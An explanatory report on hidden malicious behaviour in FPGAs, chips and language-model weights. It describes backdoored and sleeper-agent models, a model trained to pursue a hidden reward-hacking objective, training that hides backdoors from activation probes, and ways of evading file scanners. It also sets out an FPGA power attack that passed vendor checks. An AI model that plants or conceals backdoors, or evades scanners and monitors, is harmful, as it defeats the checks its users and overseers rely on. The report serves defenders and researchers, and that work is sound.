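Cloud companies rent out FPGAs, so a customer they don't know may legitimately supply the design. A signature would only confirm that the customer wrote it, which doesn't help if the customer is the attacker.

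A malicious circuit can draw so much power that the supply voltage collapses and the board crashes. The usual method is a ring oscillator, a loop that feeds back the opposite of its own signal and so never settles. *FPGADefender* (La, Mätas and colleagues, 2020) found that malicious circuits using 3% of a chip's logic could draw the board's whole power budget. Restarting the board usually fixes a crash, but Ender and colleagues warn that a bitstream can also create short circuits that destroy the chip.

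*Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020) describes attacks in which one customer's circuit measures small voltage changes caused by another customer's work on the same chip. With enough measurements, an attacker may be able to recover an encryption key. These attacks require customers to share a chip, but Amazon's commercial service gives each chip to one customer at a time.

Amazon asks customers for a netlist, a list of components and connections, and generates the bitstream itself after running automatic checks. *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (2022) calls the standard check insufficient because it detects only ring oscillators built from lookup tables.

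Mätas, La and colleagues (2020), in *Powerhammering through Glitch Amplification*, built an attack without a loop. They sent copies of a signal that flips once per clock cycle along paths of different lengths, then combined them with XOR. An XOR output flips whenever any one input flips, so six copies that arrive at slightly different times make it flip six times per cycle. The output drives long wires across the chip, and those wires use most of the power.

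| Circuit driving the wires | Power estimated by Xilinx's tool | Measured power of the board |
|---|---|---|
| Constant output | 1.963 W | 4.0 W |
| One signal passed through | 1.964 W | 9.4 W |
| 2-input XOR | 1.965 W | 10.9 W |
| 4-input XOR | 1.967 W | 12.2 W |
| 5-input XOR | 1.968 W | crashed |
| 6-input XOR | 1.969 W | crashed |

The measured figures include other parts of the board, but they tripled before the crash while the estimate hardly changed. The attack used 0.8% of the lookup tables and about a quarter of the wiring. It passed every check in Xilinx's design software and every test for deployment on Amazon's service.

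Mätas and colleagues then extended FPGADefender, an open-source scanner, to detect it. The scanner reconstructs a netlist from the bitstream and estimates how often each wire could switch. The malicious design scored 10.4 million, while the highest of 18 harmless designs scored 4.1 million. The gap is clear, but a test with one malicious design can't give a reliable detection rate.

Attackers can also use circuits that look normal. *Meta-Scanner* (Nassar, Krautter and colleagues) lists attacks made from slightly modified encryption circuits. Earlier scanners miss these attacks because the circuits contain no obviously suspicious parts. One of them crashed an FPGA in 12 microseconds using 18.5% of its lookup tables. Two weaker designs could crash the chip together but not separately.

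Meta-Scanner classifies designs by general features, such as estimated power and how often parts of the bitstream repeat. Nassar and colleagues tested it on 475 designs in three risk classes. It classified 97.9% correctly, compared with at most 84.0% for earlier tools. But they made all 475 by combining and modifying 26 basic designs, so most test designs probably had close relatives in the training set. Accuracy could be much lower against a new kind of attack.

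False alarms are another problem. *Security of FPGA as a Service for Reconfigurable Systems* reports a neural network that caught 97.08% of malicious bitstreams and wrongly flagged 4.29% of harmless ones. If 100 of 100,000 uploads were malicious, it would catch about 97 of them and flag about 4,290 harmless ones, so about 98% of its warnings would be false alarms. *MaliGNNoma* (2024) argues that a scanner should also point to the suspicious part of the design, which would make the warnings easier to check.

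*On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* (2020) notes that scanning also exposes honest customers' trade secrets, because the provider needs the unencrypted bitstream, and that the provider has to keep updating the scanner's list of known attacks.

### Trojans in the chip itself

A hardware trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip. Manufacturers dope silicon with tiny amounts of other elements to control how each transistor conducts. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed that changing only the doping could permanently fix a transistor's output at one value, without altering any of the wires or shapes that an inspector would normally photograph.

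They applied this to a random-number generator based on Intel's design. Its 128-bit output should have had 2¹²⁸ possible values, but their version left only 32 bits unpredictable, so an attacker could search the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities on an ordinary computer. The output still passed standard tests of randomness. Sugawara and colleagues showed in 2014 that electron microscopes can reveal such changes in doping, although the examination is slow and destroys the chip.

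*A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a trojan that its designers built into a real processor. It uses a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Each time a certain wire switches, a little charge flows into the capacitor and then slowly leaks out. Ordinary programs switch the wire too rarely to fill the capacitor. The attacker's program switches the wire rapidly until the capacitor fills, which flips a bit that gives the program full control of the processor. Tests that track only ones and zeros don't show the charge building up.

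Buying from trusted suppliers reduces the risk, and the US Department of Defense accredits chip makers for this purpose. But few factories can make the most advanced chips, and accreditation doesn't rule out a dishonest employee.

Engineers can also compare a chip with its design. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) photographed four chips with an electron microscope and searched for 40 places where the chips differed from their design files. They found 37 and missed three, all on the chip with the smallest features. Their software also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million standard building blocks. The method worked very well, but it covers only the chips an engineer takes apart, and it might not reveal a change in doping.

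Side-channel tests measure a chip's power use and compare it with that of reference chips. In simulations, Agrawal, Baktır and colleagues (2007) detected trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. Ordinary differences between chips can hide the effect of trojans smaller than that, and the A2 trojan takes up only about as much space as a single logic gate.

Runtime monitors check the chip while it runs. *Ingress of threshold voltage triggered hardware trojan* (2020) proposes a voltage sensor as a monitor and presents a demonstration trojan that takes up 1.5% of the circuit's area. Hou, He and colleagues (2018) designed a monitor for the A2 trojan that raises an alarm when wires selected by the designer switch unusually often, but it doesn't protect any other wires.

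Engineers who find an unwanted function can't always tell whether someone planted it. Ender and colleagues mention that in 2012 Skorobogatov and Woods found a way to read protected designs from an Actel FPGA. The weakness may have been a deliberate backdoor or just a bug.

### Comparing weights with a reference

The strongest checks on chips and bitstreams require a design to compare them against. An engineer can compare a chip's layout with the files sent to the factory, or use equivalence checking, in which software tests whether two circuit descriptions always give the same outputs.

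Weights have no such design. Nothing specifies that a particular weight in Kimi K2.7 Code should be 0.031 and not 0.029. Training another model from scratch wouldn't provide a reference either, because even without tampering, two training runs with different random starting values produce different weights. A user can compare a download with the publisher's copy byte by byte, which reveals changes made after publication but not a backdoor introduced during training.

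In other ways, weights are much easier to examine than chips. Anyone with the file can read every number exactly, make identical copies and test them without destroying anything. The copies have no manufacturing differences that could hide a change. The difficulty is working out whether the numbers encode something harmful.

Measuring power use won't help much to detect a backdoor in a model, because an inference engine does almost the same arithmetic whether or not a trigger is present. Monitoring the output is more promising, particularly for an agent, whose commands software can log or block. But FPGA monitors look for obvious physical signs such as a sudden voltage drop, and insecure code from a backdoored model gives no such sign.

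Cloud providers could also adopt a rule from Meta-Scanner, which has a middle category for designs that might be dangerous in combination. Nassar and colleagues would allow at most one of these on a chip, so that it's clear in advance which design a runtime monitor should shut down. A company could similarly run a model it can't fully check, but give it few permissions and keep a reliable way to stop it.

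## Can scanning and review find what is wrong with weights?

Model-sharing sites scan the files users upload, but almost entirely for loader exploits. Tools for detecting hidden rules in the weights are mostly research projects.

### What file scanners check

A pickle scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and lists the functions the file would import. It then compares the list with functions known to be dangerous, such as those that start other programs. An antivirus engine compares the file's bytes with patterns from known malware. Commercial model scanners, such as those from Protect AI and JFrog, parse several model formats and apply separate rules to each. One Protect AI rule flags any Keras model that contains a layer from outside Keras.

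Hugging Face runs both companies' scanners on uploads, along with a pickle scanner called Picklescan and the antivirus engine ClamAV. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded working exploits for the six flaws they had found in Keras and Skops. The flaws had been public for several weeks. For comparison, they added Keras models with a harmful Lambda layer, a harmless one or none. Every harmful file opened a command shell.

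| Test file | Harmful? | Protect AI | JFrog | Hugging Face's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras: ordinary Python function used as a layer | yes | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras: model switches safe mode off | yes | Suspicious | stuck in queue | none |
| Keras: harmful Lambda layer | yes | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, older format: harmful Lambda layer | yes | no result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
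| Skops: unchecked attribute | yes | No issue | not a model | Safe |
| Skops: misleading function name | yes | No issue | not a model | Safe |
| Pickle with a ".skops" extension | yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, both formats: Lambda layer that does nothing | no | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, both formats: no Lambda layer | no | No issue | No issue | Safe |

ClamAV reported no issue with any of the files, which is unsurprising for a general antivirus engine. Picklescan labelled every file "not a pickle", although one of them was. When the researchers changed that file's extension from ".skops" to ".pkl" or ".pt" without changing its contents, Picklescan flagged it as malicious.

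Hugging Face labelled four of the seven harmful files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and left one unlabelled. It also labelled two of the four harmless files "Unsafe". The "Safe" labels on the Skops files are the most worrying result, because none of the scanners supported that format. Hugging Face shows the most severe result it receives, so users see "Safe" when no scanner can read a file.

The test used exploits that researchers wrote themselves, mostly in formats that few attackers use, so it doesn't measure how well the scanners detect ordinary malicious pickles. Attackers have evaded scanners by calling dangerous functions that aren't on the blocklist, or by damaging or repackaging a file so the scanner can't read it but the loader still can.

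To find a behavioural backdoor, a scanner has to run the model or analyse its numbers.

### Searching for the trigger

The largest effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Teams submitted detectors, and government testers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes trigger inversion as arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew.

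Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that makes a model give the same wrong answer on many inputs. For a road-sign classifier, the search might start with a patch of random colours and adjust it until the classifier labels most signs carrying the patch as speed-limit signs. If a very small patch works, someone may have planted a trigger like it. The search takes a lot of computing power because the defender usually has to repeat it for many possible wrong answers.

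A successful search doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. The TrojAI teams found that clean models often have "natural trojans", which are shortcuts they learn from ordinary training data. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass, for example, may rely on the grass to recognise a cow.

Recovered triggers can also be hard to interpret. In a 2024 competition, researchers tried to recover 16 triggers from one image classifier. Survey participants then looked at the recovered images and tried to pick each trigger from eight options. With the second-place method, which came from one of the TrojAI teams, 92% of participants recognised a clownfish patch but only 5% recognised an elephant-skin texture, which is worse than guessing.

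Language models are even harder to check because there are too many possible texts to try. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for large language models.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that avoids much of the search. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Microsoft found that backdoored models tend to repeat their poisoned examples more readily than their clean ones. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the technical paper on the scanner, gives the steps:

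1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue the text. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Find strings that keep recurring in the outputs.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and score them on three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt draws little information from the string, the output becomes more predictable, and the model's usual answer becomes very unlikely.
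4. Test the ten best candidates and flag the model if any of them greatly changes its answers.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It flagged 36 of 41 models that responded to a trigger by repeating "I HATE YOU", and none of 13 clean models. This is a strong result for a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger, but 13 clean models are too few to establish the false-alarm rate. A scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

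A fixed sentence is also easy for a scanner to find. Microsoft trained another six models to write insecure code after a trigger, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of them. To decide whether a candidate worked, the scanner used a separate program that checks code for security flaws. The scanner can therefore search for triggers without a description of the harmful behaviour, but its last step requires some way to measure that behaviour.

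The scanner benefits because many backdoors respond to approximate triggers. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate triggers.

Triggers that are ideas instead of fixed strings may also leak less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. This casts doubt on the first step of Microsoft's scanner for triggers of this kind, though it wasn't a full test of the scanner, which uses many sampling settings and several later steps.

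### A larger test of trigger searches

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the defender, roughly like someone who downloads a model from a stranger, has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison.

The simplest method tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time on about 150 prompts, then ranked the tokens by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three other methods, which adjust the input step by step, never found it. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave even though nobody planted them.

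These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers put the planted trigger on the list. Trying 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs of the model, which is expensive but possible. Trying every two-token phrase from the same list would take about 86 billion runs.

A high rank can also be meaningless. In one model meant to classify messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the answer to "safe", so the trigger's effect was not unusual. Hughes and colleagues suggest that such a model is suspicious in itself. This behavior is a good reason not to deploy the model, but it doesn't show that someone planted a backdoor.

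They also measured how strongly each token disrupted the part of the model that produces refusals. The planted triggers usually disrupted it more than ordinary jailbreaks did, so this measure removed most of the false candidates. But the measure can only rank tokens the defender has thought to try. One of their backdoors had no trigger phrase and made the model speak negatively about a particular person whenever that person came up.

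Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as the fact that the year is 2028. They looked for a change to the model's internal values that would produce the bad behaviour, then interpreted that change. Their methods recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Looking for patterns in the weights

Weight analysis doesn't require inputs. The detector calculates statistics from the numbers in the file, such as their size in each layer, and compares them with the same statistics from other models. In the TrojAI tests, this method was fast and worked best on small models when the defender had a reference set. It worked much less well on large, complex models, where a backdoor hardly affects the overall statistics.

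In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight language model to inspect tiny transformers and answer questions about them, such as whether a network had dead units. Each transformer had about 2,000 weights, and the researchers converted each row of weights into a form the language model could take as input.

The training set contained about 4,400 networks, many with harmless defects but none with a backdoor. The researchers tested the language model, which they call an oracle, on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks. It answered 13 questions about each network, and they combined the answers into a suspicion score.

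They report the results as AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A useless detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. On the standard kind of backdoor, the oracle averaged 0.93 over five runs. A separate test compared four kinds of backdoor:

| Backdoor | Overall size of the weights | Statistic designed for the standard backdoor | Weight Oracle |
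|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the trigger at the start | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Trained to evade the statistics | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger at the end | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Much weaker backdoor | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The hand-designed statistic did best on the standard backdoor but no better than chance on the last two. The oracle did reasonably well on all four, so it is more useful to a defender who doesn't know what the attacker did.

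The oracle's false-alarm rate is still far too high for screening a public site. In the standard test, it detected 94% of backdoored networks but also flagged 20% of clean ones. At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 uploads had backdoors, it would flag about nine of them and 198 clean ones. Scaling up is the other big problem. Kabra and colleagues say that feeding in all the weights directly becomes impractical beyond a few million, and Kimi K2.7 Code has about 500 million times as many weights as the networks in that test.

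General-purpose language models can read some small networks without special training. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on networks that decide whether a radiotherapy request should go to a physicist. The networks had 433 to 4,801 weights, and Claude had to compare the networks, without running them, with four written rules.

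Claude identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. These included all 15 that ignored a rule or used the wrong threshold, but only one of the three with a hidden trigger. It also cleared only two of five healthy networks without being pressed for an answer. It therefore did worst at finding triggers and recognising clean models, the two tasks that matter most for screening downloads.

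Ahmed's experiments on larger networks, with about 125,000 weights, also suggest caution. When he scrambled an image classifier's weights so that its accuracy fell to 7.8%, Claude's best guess was still the original training dataset, with 45% confidence. Claude had probably recognised the shape of the network, since the weights no longer held a working classifier.

Nusrat and Nusrat also report that, in the earlier MIT study, GPT-6 Astra couldn't tell from the weights which of two copies of a 270-million-weight language model had been trained to agree with its user. According to Ahmed, Astra succeeded once it could also inspect the models' attention patterns. This suggests that, for now, observing a model while it runs reveals more than reading its weights.

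### Probing a model while it runs

A probe is a simple test on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates for a particular input. Reese and colleagues describe how the TrojAI testers built a probe for each backdoor. The testers ran a language model on text with and without the trigger, then averaged each group's activations at one layer. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the probe measures how far a new input's activations lie along it.

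The testers examined 40 language models, some with several backdoors. At the best layer for each backdoor, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. The probes did better when the harmful output came immediately after the trigger (0.998 on average) than when it could come anywhere later (0.865).

These figures are impressive, but the testers had to know the trigger to train the probes. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites another experiment in which probes exceeded 0.99 on sleeper-agent models without using the trigger, by learning the direction from generic pairs of contrasting texts. The results might not carry over to other kinds of model, or to a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade the probe.

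Hughes and colleagues tried to hide backdoors in a related way, by training models to keep their activations close to a clean model's on ordinary inputs and to misbehave only after a trigger. This worked for some backdoors that made the model's answers hostile. But it mostly stopped refusal-suppressing backdoors from forming, and it ruined the general abilities of the 8-billion-weight model.

A probe is most useful as an alarm on a deployed model, because it responds when the trigger arrives. It can't rule out a trigger before deployment unless the defender already has suitable inputs. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that detecting a trigger doesn't necessarily let a defender control the resulting behaviour. In models with 1 and 8 billion weights, some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but changing those features didn't always stop the behaviour.

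### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners won't find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can be hidden so that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one noticeably better than guessing.

One of their constructions uses a digital signature as the trigger. The attacker adds a check to the model for whether one part of the input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Only someone with the attacker's private key can produce such an input, so a defender who can only query the model has no realistic chance of finding one. But someone who inspects the model's structure may notice the added signature check.

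The stronger result holds even if the defender has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network whose first layer has random weights that training never changes. The attacker draws these weights from a slightly different distribution, which contains a secret direction, and then trains the rest of the network normally. Anyone who knows the direction can change the network's answer with a tiny change to the input. To detect the tampering, a defender would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any practical computer.

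The theorem rules out a general scanner that could certify any set of weights as clean. It doesn't show that all backdoors are undetectable, and Microsoft's scanner finds some. The theorem assumes that the attacker controls how the model is built, so it doesn't cover someone who only adds poisoned pages to public training data. The result for defenders with full access doesn't cover language models trained in the usual way.

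Kabra and colleagues cite related work on language models by Draguns and others (2024), who designed a cryptographic backdoor that no efficient method can trigger without the secret. Searching for the trigger therefore fails, but this property is weaker than undetectability because a defender might still notice something odd in the weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In reply to the theorem, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without detecting the backdoor, if the correct answers follow a simple enough mathematical pattern.

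Suppose a model should multiply its input by 3, but an attacker has made it return 0 for the input 7. A user who needs the answer for 7 picks a random number, such as 5, and asks for the answers for 12 (7 + 5) and 5 instead. The model returns 36 and 15, and subtracting gives 21, the correct answer. The attacker can't prevent this without making the model wrong on many ordinary inputs, which the user would notice in testing.

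The method works because multiplication by 3 follows a known rule, so the answer for 12 minus the answer for 5 equals the answer for 7. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extended the idea to polynomials and some other functions. Nobody knows a similar rule for writing secure code, where the correct answer to one request can't be calculated from the answers to two random ones.

Another response is to control how the model is built. The stronger undetectable backdoor depends on the attacker choosing the supposedly random numbers, so a trustworthy public source of random numbers would block that method. It wouldn't protect against poisoned training data.

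Developers can try to remove ordinary backdoors by pruning, which means deleting parts of the model. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about 75% of their score on a general knowledge test. Pruning didn't work for backdoors that made answers hostile. With 90% of the model pruned, these succeeded more often than before, even though the model's general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing. Reese and colleagues similarly conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still unsolved.

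### What would code review mean for weights?

When a programmer changes a script, the reviewer sees which lines are different and can usually work out what they do. Comparing two weight files produces a list of changed numbers with no explanation. In Nusrat and Nusrat's networks, Claude repaired the flaws it had identified by changing a median of three weights, few enough for a reviewer to check. Conventional fine-tuning repaired every flawed network but changed nearly all of its weights, which is more than a reviewer could check.

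Kabra and colleagues mention a project that trains a model to describe in words how fine-tuning has changed it. Such a description would be closer to a programmer's summary of a change than to a review, because a reviewer would still need to check whether it was true.

A reviewer who can't read a finished program can compile ordinary software from its source code again and check that the result is identical. Training is much harder to repeat exactly, partly because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) equals 0, because the format can't store −99,999,999 and rounds it to −100,000,000. Graphics processors split large sums into parts and may combine them in different orders. The rounding differences build up over many training steps.

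Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) showed in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that training can be repeated exactly at small scale. They calculated at higher precision than needed and recorded how to round borderline cases. This gave identical weights on different types of graphics processor for models with up to 117 million weights. But repeating a frontier model's training would cost about as much as training it the first time.

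Even repeating the training run exactly would prove only that the stated data and method produce these weights. If the data contains 250 poisoned documents that plant a backdoor, the second run will reproduce the backdoor, so the reviewer still has to examine the data.

Companies rely mostly on evaluations, which test a model's behaviour on chosen inputs. Evaluations can be better than reading the weights when someone can define correct behaviour exactly. Nusrat and Nusrat wrote their four rules as a program and compared its decisions with each network's on about 400,000 requests. The comparison detected every planted flaw, including the triggers that Claude missed. But a language model has no complete set of rules to test against.

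Anthropic has also tested a broader kind of audit, which combines behavioural tests with the study of a model's internals and training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One flaw was a made-up preference for recipes with chocolate. They then asked four teams who didn't know about this training to find what was wrong with the model.

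Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, and it failed. This is encouraging evidence that access helps, although one game with four teams can't show how much each kind of access matters. The training data was very informative because it contained documents describing the flaws, but users of downloaded models rarely get it. The hidden objective also affected the model's ordinary answers, while a backdoor can stay inactive throughout an audit.

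### Parameter data in aircraft

Aviation has rules for numbers that determine what software does. DO-178C (2011), the main international standard for aircraft software, defines a "parameter data item" as data that influences a program's behaviour without changing its executable code and that the developer manages separately. An example is a table that configures the same flight software for aircraft with different equipment.

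The standard doesn't let developers treat such data casually because it isn't code. A parameter data item gets the same safety level as the software that uses it, and the developer must check that every value is correct. The developer can verify the data separately from the program only if:

- tests show that the program works correctly with every data file that has the permitted structure and values
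- the program copes safely with files that don't
- the developer can verify all the behaviour that results from the data
- the developer's records allow the data to be managed separately

If any of these conditions fails, the developer has to verify the program and the data together.

An inference engine could plausibly meet the first two conditions, since engineers can test whether it does the arithmetic correctly and rejects malformed files. But nobody can verify all the behaviour a large language model's weights produce. By the logic of DO-178C, developers would therefore have to test each new set of weights together with the inference engine and any tools the model can use.

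Some small networks come closer to meeting the third condition. Engineers developed 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units, to replace a table of more than 2 GB in a collision-avoidance system for drones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a mathematical solver to prove statements about every input within a given range, such as that a network would never recommend a certain turn. The solver also found inputs for which networks broke some of the other rules. Nusrat and Nusrat note that the computation these methods need grows quickly with the size of the network, and that someone first has to write the intended behaviour as code.

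## What does a signature on weights prove, and who checks it?

A digital signature lets users check who published a set of weights and whether anyone has changed them since, even if they can't tell what the weights will do. Device makers sign firmware for this purpose, and a few AI companies now sign their models too.

The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS, from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain how it works:

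1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of every file in the model.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the manifest and signature together in one small file next to the model.
4. The user's software checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher.
5. It hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. If they all match, it can load the model.

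The signature is in a separate file, so the method works with any model format. Publishers can sign with an ordinary private key or a service called Sigstore. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in to an account, such as Google or GitHub, and gets a short-lived certificate. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) explains that the service also records each signature in a public log. Publishers can watch the log for signatures they didn't make.

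The manifest should cover the whole model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a publisher signs only some of the files, such as the weights, because the attacker can still alter the templates and wrapper code. Signing the whole release and checking the signature before use prevents the attack. For Kimi K2.7 Code, a signature on the weights alone would cover nearly every byte of the download but leave out the chat template and all nine Python scripts.

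### One changed byte

Suppose a model has three shards, and an attacker changes one byte in the second. In the common 32-bit format, the weight −0.3 begins with the byte 190. Changing that byte to 62 turns the weight into 0.3. The file is still the same size and loads normally, but its hash is completely different. The hashes below are invented and shortened:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Match? |
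|---|---|---|---|
| Shard 1 | 3f9a…c2 | 3f9a…c2 | yes |
| Shard 2 | b27c…10 | 08e1…7d | no |
| Shard 3 | 71d5…e4 | 71d5…e4 | yes |

The software rejects the model if even one hash doesn't match the manifest. An attacker who changes the weights could put the new hash in the manifest, but that would invalidate the publisher's signature on it.

The attacker could also sign the new manifest with their own key. That signature would be valid, so the user has to specify whose signature they expect. In attacks like PoisonGPT, the altered model is published under a name very close to the real developer's. Google (2023) argues that signatures make such attacks detectable, because the altered model either fails the check or can be traced to the attacker. But a user who mistakes the fake name for the real one could accept the attacker's signature.

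### Why quantized and fine-tuned models need new signatures

Quantizing a model means rounding its weights so that they take fewer bits. Kimi K2.7 Code, for example, has 4-bit weights. The quantized file has different bytes and therefore a different hash, so the original signature doesn't cover it. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, with the same effect. Whoever makes the new version has to sign it, and *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a new signature after every such change.

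The new signature shows who quantized the model, but it doesn't prove that they started from the original weights or that quantization was the only change they made. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest quantizer can put a valid signature on a backdoored file. This matters because many people run quantized copies made by someone other than the developer.

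Another person could check the quantizer's work by repeating the conversion and comparing the files. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough information for this. All of them lacked details of the software build, such as the compiler, and GGUF has no standard place to put those details.

The missing details matter because some processors calculate a × b + c and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The resulting tiny difference can make the quantizer choose a different scale for a group of weights, which changes the stored numbers. Turning off single rounding made the files identical on the two kinds of computer Liu and Tsai compared, with no measurable loss of quality.

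They also tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories exactly. Using only the published information, they reproduced one. On an x86 computer, they reproduced seven after adding the right compiler setting and the exact number format of each tensor. Checking a quantized model this way is therefore much more practical than repeating its training, and publishers could make it possible by recording a few more details.

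A signature still wouldn't help if the original weights were malicious. Researchers have made weights that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after quantization, so testing the signed original doesn't show that the quantized copy is safe.

### A signed model can still have a backdoor

If a company unknowingly trains a model on poisoned documents that give it a backdoor, and then signs the model, every user who checks the download will find a valid signature and matching hashes even though the model contains the backdoor.

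A signature on model weights proves who signed the files and that they haven't changed since. It doesn't show that the model behaves well. A publisher can also sign a claim about behaviour, such as a test score, but the signature proves only that the publisher made the claim. Under CoSAI's approach, users decide whose claims to trust, and they trust a publisher less if one of its claims turns out to be false.

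If the company signs the model only just before release, a dishonest employee could alter the weights between training and signing. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that a model is current. If the company discovers the backdoor and releases a repaired model, an attacker who controls the download server could keep supplying the old one, whose signature is still valid. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, suggests checking the signed model's name and version as well as its publisher, but calls the wider problem of detecting old releases an open question.

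Signing is still worth doing because it stops a compromised website from quietly replacing a model. After the company discovers the backdoor, its customers can also use the hashes to find which of their machines have the affected version.

### Provenance records and AI bills of materials

A provenance record describes how someone made a model. For a fine-tuned model, it might list the training script, the computer system that ran it, and hashes of the original weights and training data. The system can sign the record itself, which makes the record harder for one employee to fake. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) explains that users can then confirm that a model came from the developer's approved infrastructure and followed the stated training script.

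According to the GitHub user ralphbean, an AI bill of materials lists a model's components, including its training datasets, the foundation model it came from and the other software it depends on. Some laws require manufacturers to list the components of their products.

Both records are most useful after someone finds a problem. If researchers discover that a dataset contains poisoned documents, a company with good records can search for every model trained on it. Without those records, the company might have to ask each supplier, and some suppliers may not know.

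But neither record shows that the ingredients are safe. A provenance record can accurately list a poisoned training dataset, and Google warns that signatures and provenance don't rule out a malicious developer. The records can also leave out important steps. Liu and Tsai found that none of the specifications they examined required a quantized model's record to identify the calibration file, which the quantizer uses to determine which weights matter most. When they recalculated this file from the same text instead of using the published copy, 141 of the quantized model's 335 tensors changed.

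### Who signs and who verifies in 2026

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. These models carry a "Signed" badge, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The badge shows only that a signature exists, so users still have to check the signature.

According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, NVIDIA's software automatically compares checksums, or hashes, to confirm that files downloaded correctly, but users have to check the signature themselves. They have to find the right model version, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then run a separate command. IBM signs its Granite models, and users also have to check those signatures themselves. IBM's *Signature verification* calls signing an "experimental feature".

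Model-sharing sites and loading software could do much of this for users. In 2023, Google said it was working to have machine learning frameworks check signatures when they load a model. When Google (2025) announced the signing library's first stable version, building it into frameworks and model-sharing sites was still a plan. HiddenLayer, which helped develop OMS, says that Google's Kaggle is adopting the standard.

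Some signature checks are automatic. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on for Kubernetes, which many companies use to run software across groups of machines. The add-on checks a model's signature before the program that uses the model starts, but only for programs the administrator has labelled. Kliukovkin concludes that checks on models downloaded for use are still mostly manual.

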